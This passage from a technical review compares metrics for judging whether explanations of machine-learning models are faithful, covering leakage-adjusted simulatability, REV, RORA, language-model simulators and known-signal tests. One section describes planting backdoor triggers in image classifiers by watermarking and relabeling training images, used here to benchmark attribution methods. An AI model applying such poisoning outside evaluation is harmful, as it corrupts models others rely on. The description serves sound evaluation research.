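The non-leaking group supplies half of the score, however small it is. In the invented example, each non-leaking case counts four times as much as a leaking one. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking case counts about 32 times as much. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be misleadingly high if all but one do. For example, suppose 99 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 0.20. If the one remaining explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, LAS is (0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.60. If it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, LAS is −0.40.

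The scores also depend on the choice of simulator. Human explanations on SNLI scored between 1.68 and 5.34 when Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The score fell to −1.09 when they replaced T5 with another language model, RoBERTa. Dividing the cases more finely by degree of leakage usually changed the scores by less than one point.

The other problem is that LAS treats an explanation as leaking whenever the simulator can guess the answer from it, even if the explanation doesn't restate the answer. One explanation in the SNLI experiment was "A girl is not a boy." This suggests that the two sentences contradict each other, but it also gives the reason. In the film review from the first section, "the acting is superb and the ending moved the reviewer" makes the verdict obvious because it includes the evidence. A complete explanation should usually make the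 answer guessable. Meaningless explanations can also count as leaking. A simulator that guesses blindly among three options will be right a third of the time, so about a third of them will be classed that way.

Explanations that restate the answer also still earn credit in the leaking group. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) reports a LAS of 0.068 for explanations generated from the label alone, but only 0.047 for explanations generated from the label and both parts of the input.

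Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by giving explanations to the simulator only during training. They compare the simulator to an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions. The applicant might predict future decisions better if the admissions committee explained the past ones, but an explanation that only repeated the decision would not help. In one experiment, a network learned to predict people's verdicts on film reviews. With 600 training reviews, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% when the training data also showed which passages people had marked as important.

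In this test, attention and Integrated Gradients ranked highest among the attribution methods for text classification, and LIME and the plain gradient ranked lowest. LIME came first on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same task, as it had in the ERASER results. But Pruthi and colleagues tested only highlights and similar annotations of the input, so their results do not show how well the approach works for free-text explanations.

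### REV: information beyond a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. If the question asks where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", this vacuous sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." With b for the vacuous sentence, r for the explanation and y for the answer, the score is

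REV = log p(y | r and b) − log p(y | b)

Two separately trained networks estimate the probabilities. If the answer has a probability of 0.60 given the vacuous sentence and 0.90 once the explanation is added, REV is ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the vacuous sentence should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a set of detailed human explanations for CommonsenseQA. The vacuous sentences scored high on LAS and on RQ, which measures the gain in accuracy at predicting the correct label, but low on REV. Crowd workers then judged how much useful information explanations from four sources added for 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers, while LAS and RQ reversed the bottom two.

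REV also distinguishes between explanations that LAS and RQ score the same. On 250 explanations written by GPT-3, LAS was zero for 56% and RQ for 60%, because an explanation can't improve the simulator's prediction if the simulator can already predict the answer from the question. In 80% of cases, the sign of REV matched people's judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer.

The weak point is that the vacuous sentence contains the answer. If the evaluator learns to extract it, the answer's probability is already close to 1, and even an excellent explanation can barely raise it. This may partly explain why human explanations scored only 0.075 on SNLI, compared with 0.794 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low SNLI score to repetitive explanations of the form "A implies B", but the vacuous sentences for SNLI also use words such as "indicates", which reveal the label.

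Chen and colleagues list two further limitations of REV. It does not measure whether an explanation is factually true, and it can give a high score to an explanation for a wrong answer. The second is a drawback for someone who wants correct advice, but a faithfulness metric has to work for wrong predictions too, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

### RORA: training the evaluator to ignore leaks

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to remove the effect of giveaway words instead of sorting explanations into groups:

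1. Train a small model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, then use Integrated Gradients to find the words it relies on across the dataset. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words should be the ones that leak.
2. Have another network rewrite those words to suit each possible answer. One copy might say "The answer is True" and another "The answer is False", but both keep the original label.
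3. Train an evaluation model on all the copies, with a penalty that pushes it to use only clues that work equally well in each copy.
4. Give this model the question and the original explanation. The score is the log-probability of the correct answer minus the log-probability from a model that sees only the question.

They tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts include that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The table compares these explanations with three altered versions.

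| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question restated with its answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

RORA gives the facts about the same score with or without the answer, and ranks both above the two empty explanations. REV ranks the bare answer first. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaked, the case Pruthi and colleagues warned about. On ECQA, where the possible answers differ between questions, REV also ranked the useful explanations first, but LAS still scored bare answers (0.506) above human explanations (0.365).

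RORA does not remove all of the leakage. On ECQA, explanations that restated the question with its answer scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E, an older and lower-quality set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. ECQA's own explanations scored 1.30.

Jiang and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations that four language models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.36, and REV's at 0.05. The raters gave higher ratings to explanations that added information beyond the question and answer, which both metrics are meant to measure.

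The result depends on how readily the method treats a word as leaking and how strong the penalty is. In one variant, explanations that restated the answer kept a clearly positive score when the method was cautious about treating words as leaking, while a very strong penalty pushed every score towards zero. Jiang and colleagues found a wide range of settings in between that ranked explanations correctly, but they could recognise this range because they had built explanations whose correct order they knew.

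RORA may also have trouble with tasks where the evidence itself gives the answer away. For example, a small model trained on explanations of film reviews would learn that "superb" predicts a positive verdict. RORA would then train the evaluation model to ignore the word, even if it was the reason for the classifier's prediction.

### Faithful or merely useful

None of these scores directly shows that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In the RORA experiment, GPT-4 and the other language models were given the correct answers and wrote explanations for them, so there was no prediction to explain, and the scores measure how well a text supports a given answer. LAS comes closer to measuring faithfulness because its simulator predicts the model's own outputs, but a convincing explanation invented afterwards could help the simulator as much as an accurate one.

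In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude that simulatability alone cannot establish faithfulness. Their test case is an explanation that states only the predicted label. No explanation should score higher on simulatability, yet this one reveals very little about the model's reasoning.

Their experiments also show that the score depends heavily on the simulator's pretraining. On SNLI, adding the predicted label to the input raised accuracy by 9.1 points for a simulator pretrained on other text and by 54.8 points for one trained from scratch. The label was equally informative about the model in both cases, but the pretrained simulator was already more accurate without it. Chan and colleagues recommend simulators without pretraining, although these may reason less like the model they are predicting.

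### Predicting the answer to a different question

An explanation that restates the answer is less useful to an evaluator who has to predict what the model will do with a different input. Sia and colleagues use the explanation to write that input. If a model says that a photograph implies "The dog is barking at the girl" and explains that a dog is an animal, they replace "dog" with "animal" and check whether the model still says that the photograph implies the sentence. If the model says that the photograph contradicts the sentence, replacing the wrong detail with the correct one should remove the contradiction. Their score was 0.126 for explanations generated from the full information and −0.245 for those generated from the label alone, whereas LAS had ranked the label-only explanations higher.

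The test assumes that the explanation gives the whole reason. Suppose a photograph shows a man asleep indoors and the sentence is "A woman is running outdoors." The explanation "a man is not a woman" may be accurate, but the rewritten sentence, "A man is running outdoors," still contradicts the photograph, so the explanation fails the test. The method also works only for tasks like SNLI, and it depends on a language model to rewrite the sentences correctly.

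Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use pairs of real records instead. A language model might assess one patient for heart disease and explain its answer. A second language model, the predictor, sees that answer and must predict the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details. Repeating the original answer in the explanation adds nothing, because the predictor already has it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

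normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But about 6% to 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

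Even a high gain could arise simply because any sensible explanation might help a predictor. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. Most of the gain therefore does not require a model to have special knowledge of itself, although models that agree on an answer may also have similar reasons for it.

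The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in normalised gain. Some of this advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which other models never see. But Google's Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the comparison that do not write out such reasoning, also had an advantage of 1.7 points.

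## Language models in place of human readers: the ConSim replication

Studies with human simulators are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare explanations of text classifiers in more than 20,000 experimental settings for about seven dollars.

ConSim is designed for concept explanations, which describe patterns inside a classifier instead of scoring the words in its input. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies. A mathematical technique splits the values in its second-to-last layer into recurring patterns, called concepts. The explanation usually describes each concept by the five words that activate it most, and shows how strongly it supports each profession. In one prompt, the concept for "dentist" has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth"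 and "teeth".

The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In most versions, it then reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without any explanation of them.

The score is the share of these predictions that match the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. The classifier misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a simulator can't score high just by giving correct labels. Like Pruthi and colleagues, Poché and colleagues withhold explanations of the test cases to prevent leakage.

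The main simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that builds patterns only by addition, ranked first. Concepts from PCA and SVD, two other standard techniques, ranked below giving no explanation. Two of Google's Gemini models gave similar rankings.

But explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini when the prompt showed the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was taking a shortcut by classifying the texts itself. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. They acknowledge that nobody has proved human simulators would produce the same rankings.

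### A replication with word attributions and rationales

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with new classifiers, six datasets and four simulators of up to 15 billion parameters. They also added word attributions and free-text rationales written by a small language model as explanations for the example texts. Each score combines 100 test predictions from five random selections of texts.

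The replication reproduced the broad ranking of concept methods, but the explanations had little effect when the class names were visible. The table shows how each simulator's score changed when the prompt included explanations. Concepts appeared in three versions of the prompt. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Simulator | Concepts | Word attributions | Rationales |
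|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | higher in all three versions | higher | no clear change |
| Gemma-4-12B | higher in two | no clear change | no clear change |
| Phi-4 | higher in all three | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | lower in two | lower | lower |

The first three simulators averaged about 0.64 to 0.68, and concepts generally added only one to three points. Llama-3.1-8B did best with example predictions and no explanations. Poché and colleagues note that it was the weakest of the four, so its results might be dismissed as a failure of the simulator. That may be right, but it means the choice of simulator can determine whether explanations appear to help or harm.

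The test could not distinguish between attribution methods either. LIME ranked first of ten, ahead of methods such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, but its average lead over each of the others was only 0.001 to 0.004. None of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

The most basic prompt contains the task description and the class names but no example predictions or explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Suppose the classifier got 50 of 100 test texts right. A simulator that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50 times and score 0.5. A score of 0.7 means 70 matches. At most 50 of these can come from texts the classifier got right, so the simulator must also match at least 20 of the classifier's 50 errors, or 40%. If it failed to match five of the classifier's correct answers, it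 would have to match 25 of the errors, or 50%.

The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it must have made many of the same mistakes independently. This could easily happen if the texts were ambiguous or their official labels doubtful. A simulator can therefore score 0.7, and seem to understand the classifier well, just by reading the texts and giving its own answers.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the simulators matched the official label more than 90% of the time when given only the class names. But they matched the classifier's output only 45% to 53% of the time, whichever prompt they received, so neither the examples nor the explanations enabled them to predict the classifier's errors.

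The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In one test, the possible professions were dentist, physician and surgeon. SVD's main concept for "dentist" had words such as "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty", marked as evidence against that class. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent each text with few active patterns, produced a concept with "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth", marked as evidence for it. The autoencoder's concepts look far more helpful, but both sets scored 0.712.

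Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task, and that explanations change their answers only slightly. A simulator gave the same answers across prompts 77% to 90% of the time. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulators did worse without them. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered the score.

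They caution that this does not prove that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators lacked. The answers would stay the same in either case, so agreement between prompts cannot show which is true.

### How hidden class names create a new leak

Replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0" is meant to stop the simulator from using its own knowledge by hiding which class the label stands for, but an explanation can reveal it. To show this, Poché and colleagues created a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is just the name of a class. The explanation for Class_0 then lists "surgeon" as a supporting concept. The simulator can classify each new biography by itself and use the explanation to translate its answer into the anonymous label.

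This translation can raise the simulator's score considerably. With three anonymous classes and no examples, a simulator that guesses will match the classifier a third of the time. If it learns which label is which and always classifies correctly, it will match half the time, because the classifier is right half the time, even though it has learned nothing about how the classifier works. Matching some of the classifier's errors by chance or shared bias would raise the score further. Examples of the classifier's predictions also help to identify the labels, but the classifier got about half of those examples wrong.

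With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, classes-as-concepts beat every tested concept method when the class names were hidden. Its average score was 0.138 higher than the score with no explanation and 0.022 higher than that of the sparse autoencoder, the best of those methods. When the class names were visible, it scored within 0.002 of the no-explanation score.

The sparse autoencoder therefore gained about 0.116 over no explanation, less than the bare class names did. Its concepts can leak in the same way, since a reader who sees "dentistry" and "teeth" next to Class_2 can guess what Class_2 means. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain without this leak. The original ConSim results have the same problem. Explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden, and the concept words in the published example include "surgeon", "dentist" and "attorney". Removing the class names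 from the explanations would not be enough, because synonyms and related words would still identify the classes.

Withholding explanations of the test cases does not prevent this leak, because the simulator learns what the labels mean from the earlier explanations and can apply that knowledge to every new text. However, the large gain shows that at least this simulator can use explanations that contain information it needs.

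Poché and colleagues make several recommendations:

- Include more of the classifier's errors in the test.
- Include a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
- Use several simulators, preferably stronger ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

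If the classifier mislabeled 80 of 100 test texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.2. But if the examples had the same share of errors, the simulator could infer that the classifier was usually wrong. With two classes, it could then score 0.8 by always giving the incorrect label. Adding errors therefore works best when there are several classes and the simulator needs the explanations to predict which wrong label the classifier will choose. Stronger simulators may use explanations better, but they will also be better at solving the task without them. The four simulators in the replication did not write out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to larger models that do.

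### Studies that find real gains

Explanations have helped more in tests like that of Mayne and colleagues, where the simulator predicts a model's answer to a related question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with yes/no questions from StrategyQA. Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker simulator and 0.15 for a stronger one, which started from a higher accuracy. They also helped people do the same task. The language models may have improved partly because explanations made them more willing to answer. Without explanations, the weaker simulator scored only 0.405 on one type of question, worse than random guessing, apparently because it could decline to guess.

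The kind of explanation makes a large difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a language model's answer to one question about it, and a second question. They measured how much an explanation of the first answer helped GPT-5-mini predict the model's exact answer to the second question. The table shows the range of gains across three models.

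| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The near-zero result for single words fits the weak results for word attributions in the ConSim replication. The attribution method can't explain the whole difference between words and sentences, because rewording the evidence also removed most of the gain.

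Written reasoning improves predictions, but much of the gain may come from help with the task. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2. In one example, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which nearly gives away the answer to the second question, about when that office was founded. Hong and Roth also trained a small model on the explanations and then tested it without them. Only written reasoning consistently helped in that test, which is some evidence that it does more than leak answers.

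The gains that Mayne and colleagues found also depended on the task. Averaged over models, explanations achieved 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Part of the remaining gap cannot be closed, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve only 77.8% of the possible improvement, compared with 35.6% for the model's actual explanations.

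### Placebos and human results

An explanation written for a different case is a useful control for the effect of adding text. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked two language models to judge how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was. The judges always saw the SHAP scores and sometimes also saw a prose explanation of them. They were right 45.0% of the time without the prose, 47.9% with it and 45.8% with prose written for a different week. These differences were not significant.

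This task tests whether judges can estimate the forecast's error, which isn't the same as simulating the model. Another test came closer to that by asking the judges whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to its inputs. Their accuracy was 53.3% with SHAP scores alone and 57.9% with SHAP scores and prose. That difference was not significant either, but 60 weeks of data are too few to rule out a useful gain. Both tests measure what prose adds to SHAP scores, not whether the scores themselves help.

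Sun trains a simulator instead of prompting one, and compares it with one trained without explanations. Unlike ConSim, this test also gives the simulator explanations of the test cases, on the grounds that highlighting input features adds no information. But highlights can encode the answer, and a simulator trained on them could learn to decode it, as L2X's predictor did.

None of these controls shows whether language models respond to explanations as people do. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five earlier studies with human participants and ran them with 14 language models. The models' rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.65 on average. This is encouraging but imprecise, because three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions has a 50% chance of correlating positively with the human ranking.

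Kenny and colleagues left one test, which used the same collection of biographies as ConSim, out of their main results because the models did so well without help. For another study, which originally taught people to estimate blood alcohol levels, they replaced the familiar measurements with invented data, meaningless feature names and random relationships. The models could not solve this version from prior knowledge, but 13 of the 14 still ranked the explanations in broadly the same order as people had. A film review would be harder to disguise this way, because its words keep their meaning whatever the classes are called.

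## Testing the metrics on models whose reasoning is known

A more direct way to check a metric is to build a model for which the right explanation is known and see how the metric scores it. Researchers usually do this in three steps:

1. Plant a signal. For example, relabel the training data so that every film review containing "umbrella" counts as positive.
2. Verify that the trained model relies on the signal. If adding "umbrella" to negative reviews turns almost all the predictions positive, it does.
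3. Give the metric two explanations of such a prediction, one that highlights "umbrella" and one that highlights an irrelevant word. The metric should score "umbrella" higher.

A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Guessing would give 50%, but only if there are no ties. The two studies below that measure diagnosticity count ties as misses, which can make a metric look worse than chance even when it is right more often than wrong. For example, a metric that ranks 40 of 100 pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and gives both explanations the same score in the other 40, would have a diagnosticity of 40%.

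### Attributions against random scores

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity after finding that metrics gave conflicting rankings. For one short film review, LIME's attribution ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on the fraction of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes.

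Their test pairs an attribution from an established method with a list of random scores, rather than planting a signal. Random scores contain no information about the model, so the attribution should almost always be more faithful. They trained BERT and a smaller convolutional network on three text datasets, and drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives average diagnosticity.

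| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation of importance with confidence as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with confidence after removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

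The last metric scores so low because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, which leaves most pairs tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they did best on average and needed only five runs of the model per text, compared with about 87 for the two correlations.

This is good evidence that the two metrics measure something about the model, but the test only requires them to tell an attribution from noise, which is easier than ranking two serious attributions. In the remaining quarter of the pairs, the metric may have been wrong, or the attribution may have been no better than random for that text. Chan and colleagues prove that if every attribution has a chance of at least 1 − ε of being more faithful than its random partner, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value, but they do not know ε. Some of their attributions also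 come from LIME and from omitting one word at a time, so those attributions have the same built-in advantage on removal metrics as before.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same test to compare newer metrics, again because no correct highlights are available.

### Edited facts in language models

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random explanations with ones that are wrong for a known reason. They tell one copy of a language model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer, then ask both whether she is a singer. Both should answer "no". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, although equally plausible for both.

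They built four tasks this way. In one, the model counts the fruits in a list containing a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. If the edit makes the model treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, the answer is still two, but the model should now be counting the countertop and the kiwifruit. The other tasks were fact-checking, analogies about capital cities, and questions that require several facts.

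The tested metrics score free-text explanations, not attributions. Four of them alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and measure how much the answer's probability changes. One cuts the reasoning short, one replaces it with dots, one inserts a mistake and one paraphrases it. A large change raises the explanation's score, except after a paraphrase, which should not change the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen-2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B. It omits a second version of CC-SHAP, which scores explanations written after the answer.

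| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
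| Cutting short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| Inserting a word in the input | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |

Paraphrasing is the most reliable metric. It scores above 0.5 in all eight measurements, though the difference from 0.5 is statistically significant in only five. The other metrics depend heavily on the model. For example, replacing the reasoning with dots identifies the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on fact-checking, but only 28% for Gemma.

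The scores near zero in the last two rows probably come from ties. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so a simulator that predicts it correctly with one will usually do so with the other. Zaman and Srivastava also tested versions of the four reasoning-altering metrics that record only whether the answer changed. With this version, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.824 to 0.008 on fact-checking with Qwen. Simulatability is therefore uninformative in this test, but the test doesn't show that it favours unfaithful explanations.

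Paraphrasing has a weakness that this test does not expose. If a model completely ignores its written reasoning, a paraphrase won't change the answer, and the reasoning will get a perfect score. The metric can do well here because a false explanation contradicts the edited fact in the prompt, which may make the answer less stable. It might do worse when an unfaithful explanation is irrelevant to the answer.

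The test also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more likely under the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. The highest score in the table, 0.939 for CC-SHAP, comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

They also repeated the experiment with an editing method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The scores on fact-checking correlated at 0.91 with the original ones, but this is weak evidence that the choice of editing method matters little, because it depends on the two metrics that score near zero with either method. Without them, the correlation is −0.37. With the new method, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots falls from 0.824 to 0.459.

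### Triggers in images

For images, the planted signal can be a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a model output a class chosen by whoever trained it. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a faint watermark to 10% of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the resulting model put every watermarked test image in the target class, while an ordinary model did so for only 0.8% of them. The backdoored model still classified 92.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one, so the watermark must have caused the switch to the target class.

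The benchmark then runs an attribution method to explain the target class and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the method found the watermark, this removes it, and the model should predict the original class again. A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the watermark's pixels that the method ranked highly. For example, if the watermark covers 100 pixels and 70 of them are among the method's top 100, trigger recall is 70%.

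Yang and colleagues argue that restoring clean pixels avoids the mask leakage found in ROAR, because these pixels belong to a natural image and contain no information about the target class. The partly restored image also lies between two images that the model handles well, so it is less unusual than one with a hole. The argument is sensible, and the benchmark removes the main route for this kind of leakage by not retraining the model on the masks. But unlike Rong and colleagues, they don't measure how much class information the masks contain. They also acknowledge that the restored images may still differ slightly from the training data.

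The method can't replace ordinary deletion tests because it needs a copy of the image without the evidence. That copy exists only because the tester added the trigger to the original image. An ordinary photograph of a goldfish has no matching copy without the goldfish.

Among nine attribution methods, gradient methods tended to do best, while methods that add up gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, were more consistent across datasets. Ignoring the sign of the scores helped plain gradient methods on all three image datasets, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' results for ROAR. For path methods, the benefit depended on how bright the images were.

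These results compare attribution methods, not metrics. Yang and colleagues rate deletion tests, ROAR and other benchmarks against four criteria of their own, such as leaving the model unchanged, and give their benchmark the highest total. They don't run the other metrics on the backdoored models. Doing so would have shown whether those metrics give higher scores to the methods that find the trigger.

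### A model with nothing to find

The opposite experiment is to train a model on data with no signal. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Neither the tokens nor their positions could help predict the labels, and the models did no better than chance on new sequences. An attribution method that keeps selecting the same position or token is therefore suspect.

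The plain gradient often did this. Kamp and colleagues recorded the position of the top-scoring token in each test sequence and measured how far these positions were from an even spread, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum distance). For BERT on shuffled punctuation marks, the plain gradient scored 0.44, while five other methods scored between 0.23 and 0.31.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal this. On the same data, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −0.03 and 0.00. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two metrics cannot detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task.

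The near-zero scores may be correct, though. If a model hardly uses any of its input, removing a token should make no difference, whichever method chose it. There may also be a problem with the calculation. Kamp and colleagues describe measuring the change in the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use the predicted label. If removing a token lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.8 to 0.5, the score is +0.3 when label 1 is correct and −0.3 when label 0 is. With random labels, these cases cancel out, so the average would be close to zero even if the model relied heavily on that token.

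### A linear model and shuffled explanations

A linear model needs no planted signal, because its weights show how much each feature contributes. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used this to test three metrics on tabular data. They fitted a logistic regression to synthetic data and explained each prediction by multiplying every feature's value by its weight. They then shuffled these explanations among a growing share of the rows, so that more predictions were paired with another row's explanation. A valid metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows.

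Only one of the three metrics changed steadily as more rows were shuffled. It disturbs the features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's performance falls. The second metric scores an explanation by its similarity to those from other methods, and it barely changed until half of the rows had been shuffled. Barr and colleagues point out that such a metric would give bad explanations high scores if most of the candidates were bad. The third, called PGI, adds a little random noise to the top few features and measures the change in the model's output. Its score went up and down as the shuffling increased.

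PGI's failure may be due more to the choice of correct explanation than to the metric itself. As in the earlier example with output 3a + b, ranking features by weight times value can give a different order from ranking them by weight alone. PGI adds noise of the same size to each feature, so it favours ranking by weight alone, regardless of the feature values, and an explanation from another row may score just as well. A logistic regression's output is not exactly linear, so this may not explain the whole result.

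Barr and colleagues then used the three metrics to rank explanations on four public datasets and found little agreement among the rankings. On a dataset of spam emails, PGI ranked random explanations above one version of Integrated Gradients, and the version it ranked best changed twice as the number of disturbed features increased.

### Agreement between metrics

When the right explanation isn't known, researchers can still test whether a metric gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods from psychological testing for this purpose. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks several attribution methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

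α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. The highest alpha was 0.48, for the area over the perturbation curve with the most relevant pixels removed first. Leaving out the edge detector lowered it to 0.37. Filling the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it to 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without. Alpha never exceeded 0.18 for a metric that correlates each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

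A low alpha means that the average ranking is a poor guide to which method will work best on the next image, which is what a doctor with one scan needs to know. The average ranking can still be right, and with 10,000 images the averages were very precise. The low alpha may also partly reflect real differences between images in which method is best.

The edge detector provides stronger evidence of a problem, because it doesn't use the model and so cannot be faithful to it. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, edge detection was among the best-scoring methods. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little of the information needed for classification.

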